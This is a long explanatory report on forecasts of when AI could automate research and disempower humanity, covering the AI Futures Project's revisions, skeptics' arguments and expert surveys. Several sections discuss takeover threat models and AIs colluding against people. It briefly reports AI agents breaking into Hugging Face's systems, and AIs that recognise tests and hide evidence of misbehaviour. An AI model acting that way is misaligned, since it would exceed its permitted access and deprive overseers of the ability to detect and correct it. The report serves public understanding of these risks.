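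He then kept 2027 as his median for more than two years. Between January 2025 and January 2026, he pushed it back by about three and a half years. By then he thought AGI was about five years away, slightly longer than he had estimated in December 2022.

Lifland's median fell by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025, and new evidence explains only part of the change. In 2021 he deliberately gave early dates less weight because he thought that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on AI and AI safety. In 2024 he moved his forecast earlier, partly because he was spending time with such people. The two forecasters also influence each other, so a shift by both in the same direction is weaker evidence than two independent shifts would be.

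### Why the dates moved later in 2025

In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. He explained in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that AI was unlikely to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, because time horizons would have to double every 96 days, twice as fast as their long-term trend. His estimate for the start of 2033 fell less, from 50% to 45%. Kokotajlo agreed with the direction of the change and moved his own median to the end of 2029.

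The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the dates later again. Using Lifland's median value for every uncertain number, the model published alongside *AI 2027* gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the new model gave December 2031. The project divides the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
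| New estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Progress also depends on computing power for experiments | 1 year |

The two-year item came partly from a mistake about diminishing returns. The old model implicitly assumed that improvements to AI software never get harder to find, so AI that doubled the speed of research would double the rate of progress forever. The old model also overestimated how much AI less capable than a superhuman coder would speed up research, and a programming bug caused about half of that overestimate.

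Only about 0.6 years of the five-year delay came from measured AI time horizons growing more slowly than the old model had predicted. Most of the rest came from the team correcting its own work.

The authors' final forecasts changed less than the model's. Lifland had distrusted the old model, and in April 2025 he forecast a superhuman coder in 2030, when the model gave December 2028. Kokotajlo felt that the new model conflicted with his intuition that an Automated Coder (AC) was less than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model. He still expected roughly the events of *AI 2027*, perhaps taking a year or two longer.

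Kokotajlo also wrote that he had private information supporting earlier dates, and that he would probably move his estimate earlier within about three months. A forecaster who expects to revise an estimate in a particular direction should normally do so immediately, so his date of December 2030 was probably somewhat later than his evidence justified.

### The headlines of January 2026

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of humanity. The AI Futures Project listed errors in articles by the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post, the Daily Mirror and Inc. Some articles implied that the team had been confident about 2027. All except Inc exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode (the most likely year) with a result from the new model.

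The same four newspapers also mistakenly presented Lifland's forecast as Kokotajlo's. The model's website showed results for Lifland's settings by default, and a note in the corner of the page identified them as his. The team has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI about two and a half years later, from 2028 to December 2030. Lifland moved his about three and a half years later over the same period, from 2031 to January 2035. These are not dates for human extinction, although in its headline, Inc described Kokotajlo as predicting that AI would end humanity in 2027. Even in the *AI 2027* ending where everyone dies, the killing happens in 2030.

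The team accepted some of the blame because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. It wrote to each publication, but only one replied, denying that it had made a mistake.

In October 2026, Voss repeated an error that had already been corrected. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January 2026. Neither year matches the record, and by October Kokotajlo had been moving his forecast earlier for six months.

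### The return to earlier dates

The team has revised its forecasts three times since January 2026, each time toward earlier dates. The first two revisions moved the medians for an AC as follows.

| | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

In April, the AI Futures Project cited continued rapid growth in time horizons and the popularity of AI coding tools. Anthropic's tool, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. The team also gave a little weight to repeated predictions by researchers at AI companies that automated research was close.

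Kokotajlo wrote in December that he would move his dates earlier if time horizons kept growing at the current pace or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. At the time, he thought progress on test scores was more likely than not to slow within a year or two. The April revision therefore followed from conditions he had set in advance, but it also rested on his new judgment that an AC would need a time horizon of one year instead of three. That judgment accounts for six or seven months of his change, more than a third of the total.

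A similar judgment, about how long a time horizon an AC would need, explains much of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland. With Kokotajlo's April settings, the model gave a date of June 2028 for an AC. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project changed two of those settings to Lifland's values. Letting time horizons double every 4.5 months instead of every 4 moved the date to October 2028. Requiring Lifland's much longer horizon moved it to December 2029, most of the way to his median.

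The August revision was small, and its authors said better methods had made them more confident. It also made every forecast conditional on AI progress being as fast as technically feasible, so the August forecasts can't be compared exactly with earlier ones. If a government intervenes to slow progress, nobody will be able to check the forecasts directly.

In August, a reader noted that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was less than two and a half years away, or early 2029 at the latest. The reader was troubled that Lifland's median was still several years later, so the ratio between the times left in their forecasts had grown. Lifland replied that the ratio could mislead, because forecasts of one day and ten days would call for much the same action, but he agreed that the lasting gap was "somewhat concerning".

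The largest revision came in November, prompted by METR's estimate of a twofold speedup at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the part of the speedup due to AI was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. By November 10, all the authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027. METR would not have been surprised, however, if Anthropic's true speedup was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

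Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, so some authors' medians for that milestone fall before the end of 2027 and others' fall after it. Doing all white-collar work may be easier than matching top experts at everything, so these estimates don't translate exactly into dates for AGI. Even so, they suggest a large change for Lifland, whose median for AGI was around mid-2033 in April.

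### Progress compared with the story

The team also checks its dates by comparing real events with *AI 2027*. For each measurable prediction, it divides the actual change since April 2025 by the change predicted for that period. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65% of the story's pace. A preliminary update in July put the figure at about 75%, and the August revision gave a range of 70% to 90%.

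To convert a pace into a date, we divide the time an event takes in the story by that pace and add the result to the story's start date. The story begins in April 2025 (2025.25), and the team places the AC at the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. At 75% of the story's pace, the AC takes 1.75 / 0.75 = 2.33 years and arrives in mid-2027. The table applies the same method to superintelligence, which the story reaches at the end of 2027.

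| Pace | AC arrives | Superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | Early 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 60% | Early 2028 | Late 2029 |

Kokotajlo treats this as another forecasting method, and in August it led him to move his date for the AC one month earlier. The method assumes that the ratio stays constant. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would delay the dates, but they also expected help from AI to bring them forward.

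The authors are grading their own work, and the pace they find depends on how they combine the predictions. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. The authors preferred the lower figures. In August they dropped some older predictions and changed how they graded research speedups, so the rise from 65% doesn't come only from faster progress.

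AI 2027 was most wrong about how much attention the public would pay to AI. In the survey the team had chosen as its measure, AI had become no more prominent in people's minds. Including this result lowers the average pace and so gives later dates, even though public attention hardly affects how soon an AC will arrive.

The AI Futures Project also checked the story's predictions about events that are harder to measure. It thought the chapter on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The chapter on mid-2026 was less accurate. In the story, China's government merges the country's AI projects and devotes huge resources to catching up, but the team saw no sign of this. Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't secured their systems as well as the fictional OpenBrain had. But the story's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the measured gap of seven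 months.

In August, the speedup that AI gives to research was further behind the AI 2027 scenario than most other measures were. Less than three months later, METR estimated that the speedup at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. It is more likely that at least one of these estimates was badly wrong than that the speedup changed so much in so short a time. The speedup is also the measure that matters most for when AI research becomes automated.

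### What follows for a takeover date

The AI Futures Project regularly revises its dates for AGI and related milestones, but not for a takeover. Anyone who wants to update the takeover date has to assume how much time would pass between those milestones and a takeover.

If every event in *AI 2027* slipped in proportion, then at 75% of the story's pace the point of no return would move from December 2027 to late 2028, and the killing would move from mid-2030 to spring 2032. At 65%, these dates would be mid-2029 and spring 2033. The dates for the killing are less reliable, because the killing depends on robots and factories in the story, and the team calculated the pace mostly from progress in AI itself.

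Another assumption is that the lag between AGI and takeover stays the same, although the team was also changing its view of that lag. Under this assumption, the takeover date moves by as many years as the AGI date. Kokotajlo's takeover date would have moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026, then about a year and a half earlier by April 2026.

In the *AI 2027* model, once AI had automated research, each doubling of its research speed took about 30% less time than the one before. In the median case of the December 2025 model, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if better research taste were the only source of progress, but growth in computing power partly offsets this. Overall, the AI Futures Project found a 38% chance that takeoff would be at least as fast as the old model's median. Under the new model, the takeover date should therefore move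 later by more than the AGI date.

Kokotajlo and Lifland may also disagree about how the timing of research automation affects the speed of takeoff. Lifland expects late automation to bring a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo suspected in December 2025 that it might bring an extremely fast one, because companies would have built up vast amounts of computing power by then. The first AIs to automate research might also use that power very inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for improvement. If he is right, each year of delay to AGI would delay a takeover by less than a year.

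### A plan for 2040 and testimony to the Senate

In July 2026, the team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a deal between the major powers, according to Axios' *First look*. The US and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify. AI companies would let outsiders check their safety work by revealing "everything but the model weights". The weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI.

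Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good, even if the audience probably wouldn't listen. The team's forecasts assume that nothing like Plan A happens, so a forecast of 2027 is consistent with a plan for 2040.

Kokotajlo also asked for a slowdown when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026. Senators had called the hearing after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo guessed that there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. The guess matched his August forecast for an SAR, but the November revision made it out of date within six weeks.

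He gave the senators no date for a takeover. He came closest when he said he feared that if AIs far more capable than those in the Hugging Face incident misbehaved "in a year or two", people might not notice until it was too late. He said misbehavior is becoming harder to detect because AIs increasingly know when people are testing them, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting better at hacking and so at hiding evidence.

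Another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, gave a similar date, telling the senators that leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Several senators worried more about China. Joni Ernst said China wouldn't pause if the US did, while Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate without restraint.

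Kokotajlo asked for much more openness from AI companies and for limits on how much of their computing power they use for AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power this way, and suggested 10% as an example of a limit, which would leave the rest for customers and safety research. He argued that the public could tell whether a slowdown was real by checking whether the companies' progress toward automated research had visibly slowed.

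## Why do some researchers expect it much later, or not at all?

Other researchers expect AI to become capable of disempowering humanity a decade or more later than Kokotajlo does, or doubt that it ever will. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides the view they argue against into three predictions: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very soon after. Each prediction combines a direction with a speed. By late 2026 the best-known critics mostly accepted the direction but disputed the speed, or how much an AI could do with intelligence alone.

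### Chips and experiments

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better software, without many more chips, would set off an intelligence explosion that fits perhaps ten years of progress into six months. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo published on November 27, Erdil said the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in such an explosion, and he gave it a 10% to 20% chance within three years. In the introduction, Patel puts the chance of an explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20% for Erdil and more than 50% for Kokotajlo.

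Experiments could limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, seven of them for thinking and coding and three for running experiments. If AI did all the thinking and coding instantly, the project would still take three weeks, so research would go only about 3.3 times as fast. To go faster, AI would have to learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, or the project would need more chips. A much larger supply of chips requires more factories and power stations, which would be built quickly only if AI automated a large part of the economy.

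This argument mainly lengthens the lag between automated research and superintelligence. It also makes automation of the whole economy a more important milestone, and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. In 2025 he told Patel that AGI was three decades away, or around 2055. At that time, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he thought acting as an independent agent was much harder for AI than specialized tasks. Erdil has therefore moved his date about 15 years earlier in less than two years, although AGI and full automation may not be quite the same milestone.

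If AI can't take over until the economy can run without people, Erdil's figures imply a median of around 2040 for the capability to disempower humanity. If superintelligence is enough, the capability could come earlier, and the chance of an explosion before 2029 matters a great deal. If such an explosion would also lead to full automation by 2040, then a 20% chance before 2029 and a 50% chance by the end of 2040 mean about ten percentage points of probability in each of the next two years, but only 2.5 in each year from then through 2040. If the chance of an explosion is instead 10% over three years, the low end of Erdil's own range, the probability is spread almost evenly. Either way, a median of 2040 is compatible with a serious chance of a takeover this decade. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo didn't consider the difference between their probabilities huge, and that both think either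 figure calls for a sensible plan.

Kokotajlo thinks progress will probably accelerate a lot once AI companies have fully automated AI research. He expects today's limitations, such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data, to "melt away" as that happens. But this assumes that automated researchers can find large improvements without many more chips, and Erdil doubts they can.

Erdil's view would be wrong if progress kept accelerating at a company whose supply of chips was growing slowly, and METR's estimate of a twofold speedup at Anthropic is some evidence against it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". Still, a twofold speedup is smaller than the one in the ten-week example, where experiments remain a firm limit. The next few doublings in speed would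 be much more informative than the first.

By next year, Erdil also expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store, and AI that can control robots doing simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. He expects these large advances despite his late median, so their arrival would not be a reason to abandon his view.

### Deployment and institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly through the economy. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and say people should not think of it as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Scott Alexander once supposed in an Astral Codex Ten post that late forecasts from researchers at Epoch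 AI, where Erdil used to work, depended mostly on slow spread, but he added a correction after someone from Epoch denied it.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the rise of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from the legal review site Jotwell, creating a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and getting many law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Invention can happen very quickly in a laboratory, but diffusion depends on how fast people and organizations change.

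On this view, a more intelligent AI is not automatically more powerful, because it has no authority over a hospital or an army until somebody grants it. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an October interview with Narayanan, takes its title from this idea. The argument can add many years to the lag. It also changes the threshold, because when AI could take control then depends on institutions' decisions, which nobody can predict from trends in AI ability.

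In response to the advances of 2026, the two have restated their position but not given it up. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization, STABL, on November 10 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, call it transformative, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they still think human and organizational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than AI's abilities will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials continue to take years. They don't treat such delays as permanent, and want to study how to shorten them safely.

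Narayanan had given a more detailed answer in September, when Anthropic published a chart showing how much of its research work AI does. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since roughly reached that point, and Narayanan finds that they still need engineers, release software only moderately faster, and have not clearly improved it for users. He expects much the same in research, with AI taking over every task that people can specify and people doing the essential but hard-to-define work in between.

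He also doubts that making researchers more productive will speed up progress. By most measures, science as a whole has slowed while individual scientists have become more productive. AI could make the slowdown worse, because researchers who use the same few models may come to have similar ideas.

However, Narayanan argues that people can stay in control only as long as they oversee the process at enough points, and that "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), a closed loop in which AI builds better AI without people, could end this. So his argument gives little reassurance about what happens if a company decides to close the loop, and several companies are trying to automate research. Narayanan considers the loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. OpenAI has written that nobody should pursue fully autonomous RSI until it is safe.

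Paul Christiano disputes the idea that AI must spread before it becomes dangerous. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (November 16, 2026), he argued that people might have very little chance of controlling a system trained entirely inside a data center. He gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. This is one of the few published estimates of when AI could be close to capable of disempowering humanity, and one of the earliest. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

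Alexander accepts that diffusion is slow but thinks AI may improve faster than it spreads. He has estimated how long several steps would take after AGI arrives.

| Time from AGI until | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | Not given |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
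| AI with its own laboratories and factories could fit a century of technological progress into a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |

On these medians, AI surpasses the best humans six years before ordinary AGI has reached even half of the jobs it could do. Alexander bases the ten-year estimate partly on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after it became invaluable for them. AI has so far spread faster, and an AGI could do much of the work needed to adopt it, such as connecting itself to a company's systems and training the staff. Alexander allows for a longer delay mainly because of regulation, though he notes that regulation has held up Waymo's self-driving cars by only about five years.

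Institutions could also hand over power willingly. In *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum points out that Narayanan himself has described a future in which chief executives leave most big decisions to AI. An executive who almost always accepts the AI's advice still counts as a human in the loop, but provides little oversight. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains most of its power through such trust, so the more readily institutions trust AI, the sooner that scenario would happen.

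If an AI seized and held important systems that nobody had connected it to, that would count heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The break-in at Hugging Face is a minor example, since OpenAI's agents got into another company's systems without anyone deploying them there, but breaking into a company is much easier than governing a country. The evidence from software companies supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the economy, where most of the delays they describe occur. It is weaker evidence about an AI that could win by force, hacking or persuasion, because such an AI wouldn't need to wait for anyone to adopt it.

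### The limits of current methods

In 2025 several prominent researchers argued that the methods behind today's AI would not be enough for it to match people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he expected progress from 2026 onward to depend on new research ideas, after five years in which it had come mainly from scaling up. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, thought AGI was still a decade away.

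Patel was a skeptic at the time. His *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* described companies paying for practice environments to teach models individual skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that this effort would be pointless if AI were about to learn on the job as people do.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, presented a more moderate version in *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026). He accepted that AI was transforming engineering and research, and expected a year or more of rapid progress, but didn't think this would lead to a fast takeoff. He found it hard to imagine language models taking another big step, and wasn't sure which tasks they would master that year apart from coding and operating a computer through text commands.

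The starting milestone will come later if current methods fall short, and it may depend on a discovery whose timing nobody can predict. If current methods do automate research but then yield diminishing gains, as Lambert's title suggests, the milestone may come soon, but the lag after it will be long.

The best evidence for the skeptics comes from tests of open-ended research. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) describes a test in which Kapoor's team gave an AI system the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a certain kind of neural network. For each question, the system had six days and $3,000 of computing credit to do the research and write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results, because they knew the subject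 better than an ordinary reviewer and had more reason to check carefully.

The system ran hundreds of experiments in a few days without getting stuck, and caught some of its own fabrications, but its two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. It settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't backtrack when a method failed, and reviewed its own work so leniently that it narrowed its conclusions until they meant little. It also left much of its time and computing power unused. Kapoor concluded that full automation of open-ended research is still far off. Other researchers thought stricter software around the model would fix some of these faults. Two papers are a small sample, and the model, Claude Opus 4.8, is no longer Anthropic's best.

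In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) ran a narrower, measurable test. They asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen. In the human technique, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. If agents matched the human result on several such papers, skeptics would find it hard to maintain that AI can't do original research.

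Outside AI research, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. OpenAI's own figures also vary widely by task. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs its models.

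Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think the gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones is growing. The most impressive results of 2026 were in mathematics, mostly on problems that a proof or counterexample can settle. But Hall and Myers also cite an analysis finding that AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. If so, AI may just learn to choose good questions late, and the low scores could soon be out of date.

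The mathematical results changed Patel's mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still held that models lack basic learning abilities and that it is naive to expect a model like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work.

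These positions are compatible if AI can automate AI research without first being able to do everything else. Current methods would then only need to produce a good AI researcher, and automated researchers could look for the missing methods. This is the best reply to Sutskever's point about generalization because it accepts that point. The reply works only if AI research is mostly checkable, like mathematics. Researchers can train a model and measure its score, but it is much harder to check a decision about which of a hundred ideas deserves a month of scarce computing time, and Kapoor's system made such decisions badly.

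### Many AIs under shared rules

A different argument is that AI may never take over, even though it will become far more capable than people. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, Erdil and his then colleague Matthew Barnett questioned stories about a single AGI that decides everyone's fate, and preferred to think about many separate agents and the economic forces acting on them.

Guive Assadi has a more specific version of this argument, which the AXRP host Daniel Filan summarized for Lifland. Many AIs with different goals will have to trade with one another, so they will need something like property rights. If people bring early AIs into the existing property system, later AIs will have a reason to keep it. An AI that killed humans and took their property because they were obsolete would set a precedent that better AIs might one day use against it.

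If this argument is right, an AI would need to be more capable to disempower humanity, because an AI trying to take over would have to defeat both humanity and every other AI that benefits from the rules. If the rules always held, no AI would ever become capable of disempowering humanity.

Fear of setting a precedent would deter AIs from seizing human property only if they thought stronger AIs were likely enough to follow it. Suppose the AIs acting together could seize everything humans own, but with probability *p* stronger AIs will later appear and treat them the same way. If they respect property, they keep their own share of the world's wealth. If they seize the rest, they keep everything with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise lose it all. They therefore do better by respecting property only if *p* is larger than the share that humans own. If humans own 90% of everything, the AIs must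 be more than 90% sure that stronger ones are coming, but if humans own 10%, a chance of just over 10% is enough. The deterrent is weakest early on, when humans still own nearly everything, though early AIs would also find human property hardest to seize.

Lifland objected that *p* must eventually fall, because "there are limits to intelligence" and AIs close to the limit would have no stronger successors to fear. Filan replied that reaching the limit might take a very long time. Lifland expects that at some point in a fast takeoff, one actor or a small group could take over the world if it chose to. Many AIs might exist afterwards, but under conditions set by that choice.

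Lifland also thinks competition may not last until then. During a fast takeoff, a two-month lead is very large. Chips would be worth so much more to the leader than to its rivals that it might buy theirs, and governments might come to trust only one company's AI. Even if several companies stayed level, their AIs might all be misaligned, and Lifland thinks these AIs could probably cooperate against people, depending on how similar their goals were.

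Lifland concedes that having three equal companies would be much better than having one for preventing a concentration of power, and that loyal AIs could watch for rogue ones, making escape less attractive. He also expects more global governance even in a world with many AIs, because somebody might otherwise build a technology that destroys everything.

It would be strong evidence against Assadi's view if AIs from different developers secretly helped each other against their operators, or if one company pulled far ahead of the rest. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so it can't show whether the company is outpacing its rivals. Epoch AI has measured a seven-month gap between American and Chinese models, but how much that gap matters depends on how fast AI advances. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in nine months, so a rival seven months behind would be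 nearly helpless. If the need for chips and experiments slows progress as much as Erdil expects, the same rival would have years to catch up before anyone could take over.

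## What do surveys of experts and forecasters show?

Most people who study AI have never published a dated forecast, so surveys are the main way to find out what they expect. Two surveys conducted a few months apart in the first half of 2026 gave median dates for AGI that differed by 17 years.

The earlier survey went to people attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders who work on risks to humanity's survival. They answered in February, and 59 of them allowed the organizers to publish their answers. Their median estimate of the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing was 2033.

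The later survey went to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions about the near future. More than 260 experts and superforecasters took part between April 20 and May 11. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a median date of 2050. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047 under the same condition.

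The two groups were answering different questions.

| | Safety leaders | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI must be able to do | More than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical ones | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| How well | Better than human workers | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile |
| Cost | Less than human workers | Up to five times as much as human workers |
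| Availability | Someone could build it | Customers can buy it |
| Further condition | None | More than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists |
| Median date | 2033 | 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100 |

### Where the 17 years come from

The assumption in the last row makes the gap between the LEAP experts and the safety leaders look smaller than it is. The LEAP experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming it arrives this century. They put the chance of that at 80%, so their overall chances are 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% in about 2057. The safety leaders' estimate of 2033 doesn't depend on that assumption, so the comparable gap is about 24 years.

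Parts of LEAP's definition should also make its date earlier. The definition leaves out physical work, and one safety leader would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs. The definition also allows AI to cost more than a person.

Other parts of LEAP's definition push the date later. A single difficult profession can delay AGI under that definition, whereas the safety leaders could ignore almost a tenth of all roles. Companies must also be selling the system, and most of the panel must agree that it qualifies. If Ord is right that AGI has no clear boundary, experts could argue for years about whether it had been reached. Nobody has asked the same people both questions, so the size of these effects is unknown.

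Selection probably explains much of the rest of the gap. As Lifland assumed in 2021, people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on AI safety, and so to be invited to a summit about it. The 59 safety leaders' answers ranged from 2027 to 2045, all earlier than the median LEAP expert's. Different definitions alone are unlikely to have produced that result.

Answers can vary widely even among people who work on AI safety. In a survey of 44 researchers published in 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what their operators intended. The median was 70% among his colleagues at MIRI and 26% among everyone else who named an employer. A few more replies from one organization could have noticeably changed the overall result.

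Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 safety researchers, academics and engineers. They rated the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.9 and academics 3.2. The least worried people also knew the least about ideas from safety research, such as the argument that AIs with very different goals would all have reason to avoid being shut down. Learning these arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them. Only about ten of the participants were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program.

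Selection effects don't show which group is right. The safety leaders may have thought harder about AGI than anyone else, but they also share friends, reading lists and conferences, so their 59 answers provide much less evidence than 59 independent answers would.

### A broader sample of AI researchers

Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, tried to avoid this problem by inviting everyone they could reach who had recently published at a leading AI conference or in a leading journal. In summer 2022, 738 researchers who had published at two conferences answered. In October 2023, the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six venues, and 2,778 replied.

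Grace and colleagues used two questions to ask when human-level AI would arrive. Some respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions were about when this would be feasible, not when it would be adopted.

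| A 50% chance by | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

The dates respondents gave for AI doing every task and for full automation of jobs were 69 years apart in 2023, and more than 60 years apart in both earlier surveys. They should be close together, because a machine that can do every task in a job can presumably do the job. Grace and colleagues don't know why they differ so much. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, and then think of an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Picturing the hardest job may have made full automation seem harder. Also, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without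 major disruption.

Rewording the question with almost no change in meaning moved the estimated date by more than twice the gap between the safety leaders' estimate and LEAP's. Asking for a year instead of a probability also halved the estimated time until high-level machine intelligence, and the safety leaders were asked for a year.

AI Impacts also asked about disempowerment, using three versions of one question and giving each respondent only one of them:

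- How likely are future AI advances to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"?
- How likely is human inability to control future advanced AI systems to cause this?
- How likely are future AI advances to cause it within the next 100 years?

In 2023 the median was 10% for the version about control and 5% for the other two. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the version about control should have had a lower median than the other version without a deadline. The version about control is the closest of the three to a question about an AI takeover, but it doesn't cover timing.

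Critics have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part in the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace replied that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that committed campaigners didn't produce the result, but it also means that many of the answers came from people who had barely considered the subject. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction and how much to disempowerment.

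The survey's age is now a bigger weakness. The team ran another survey in 2024 but had not released the results when the *FAQ* appeared. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still listed 2047 as the latest result from a large expert survey. Researchers had moved their estimate 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 14 months before October 2023. They have since seen three more years of progress, so 2047 is a poor guide to what they think today.

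### Forecasts of a catastrophe

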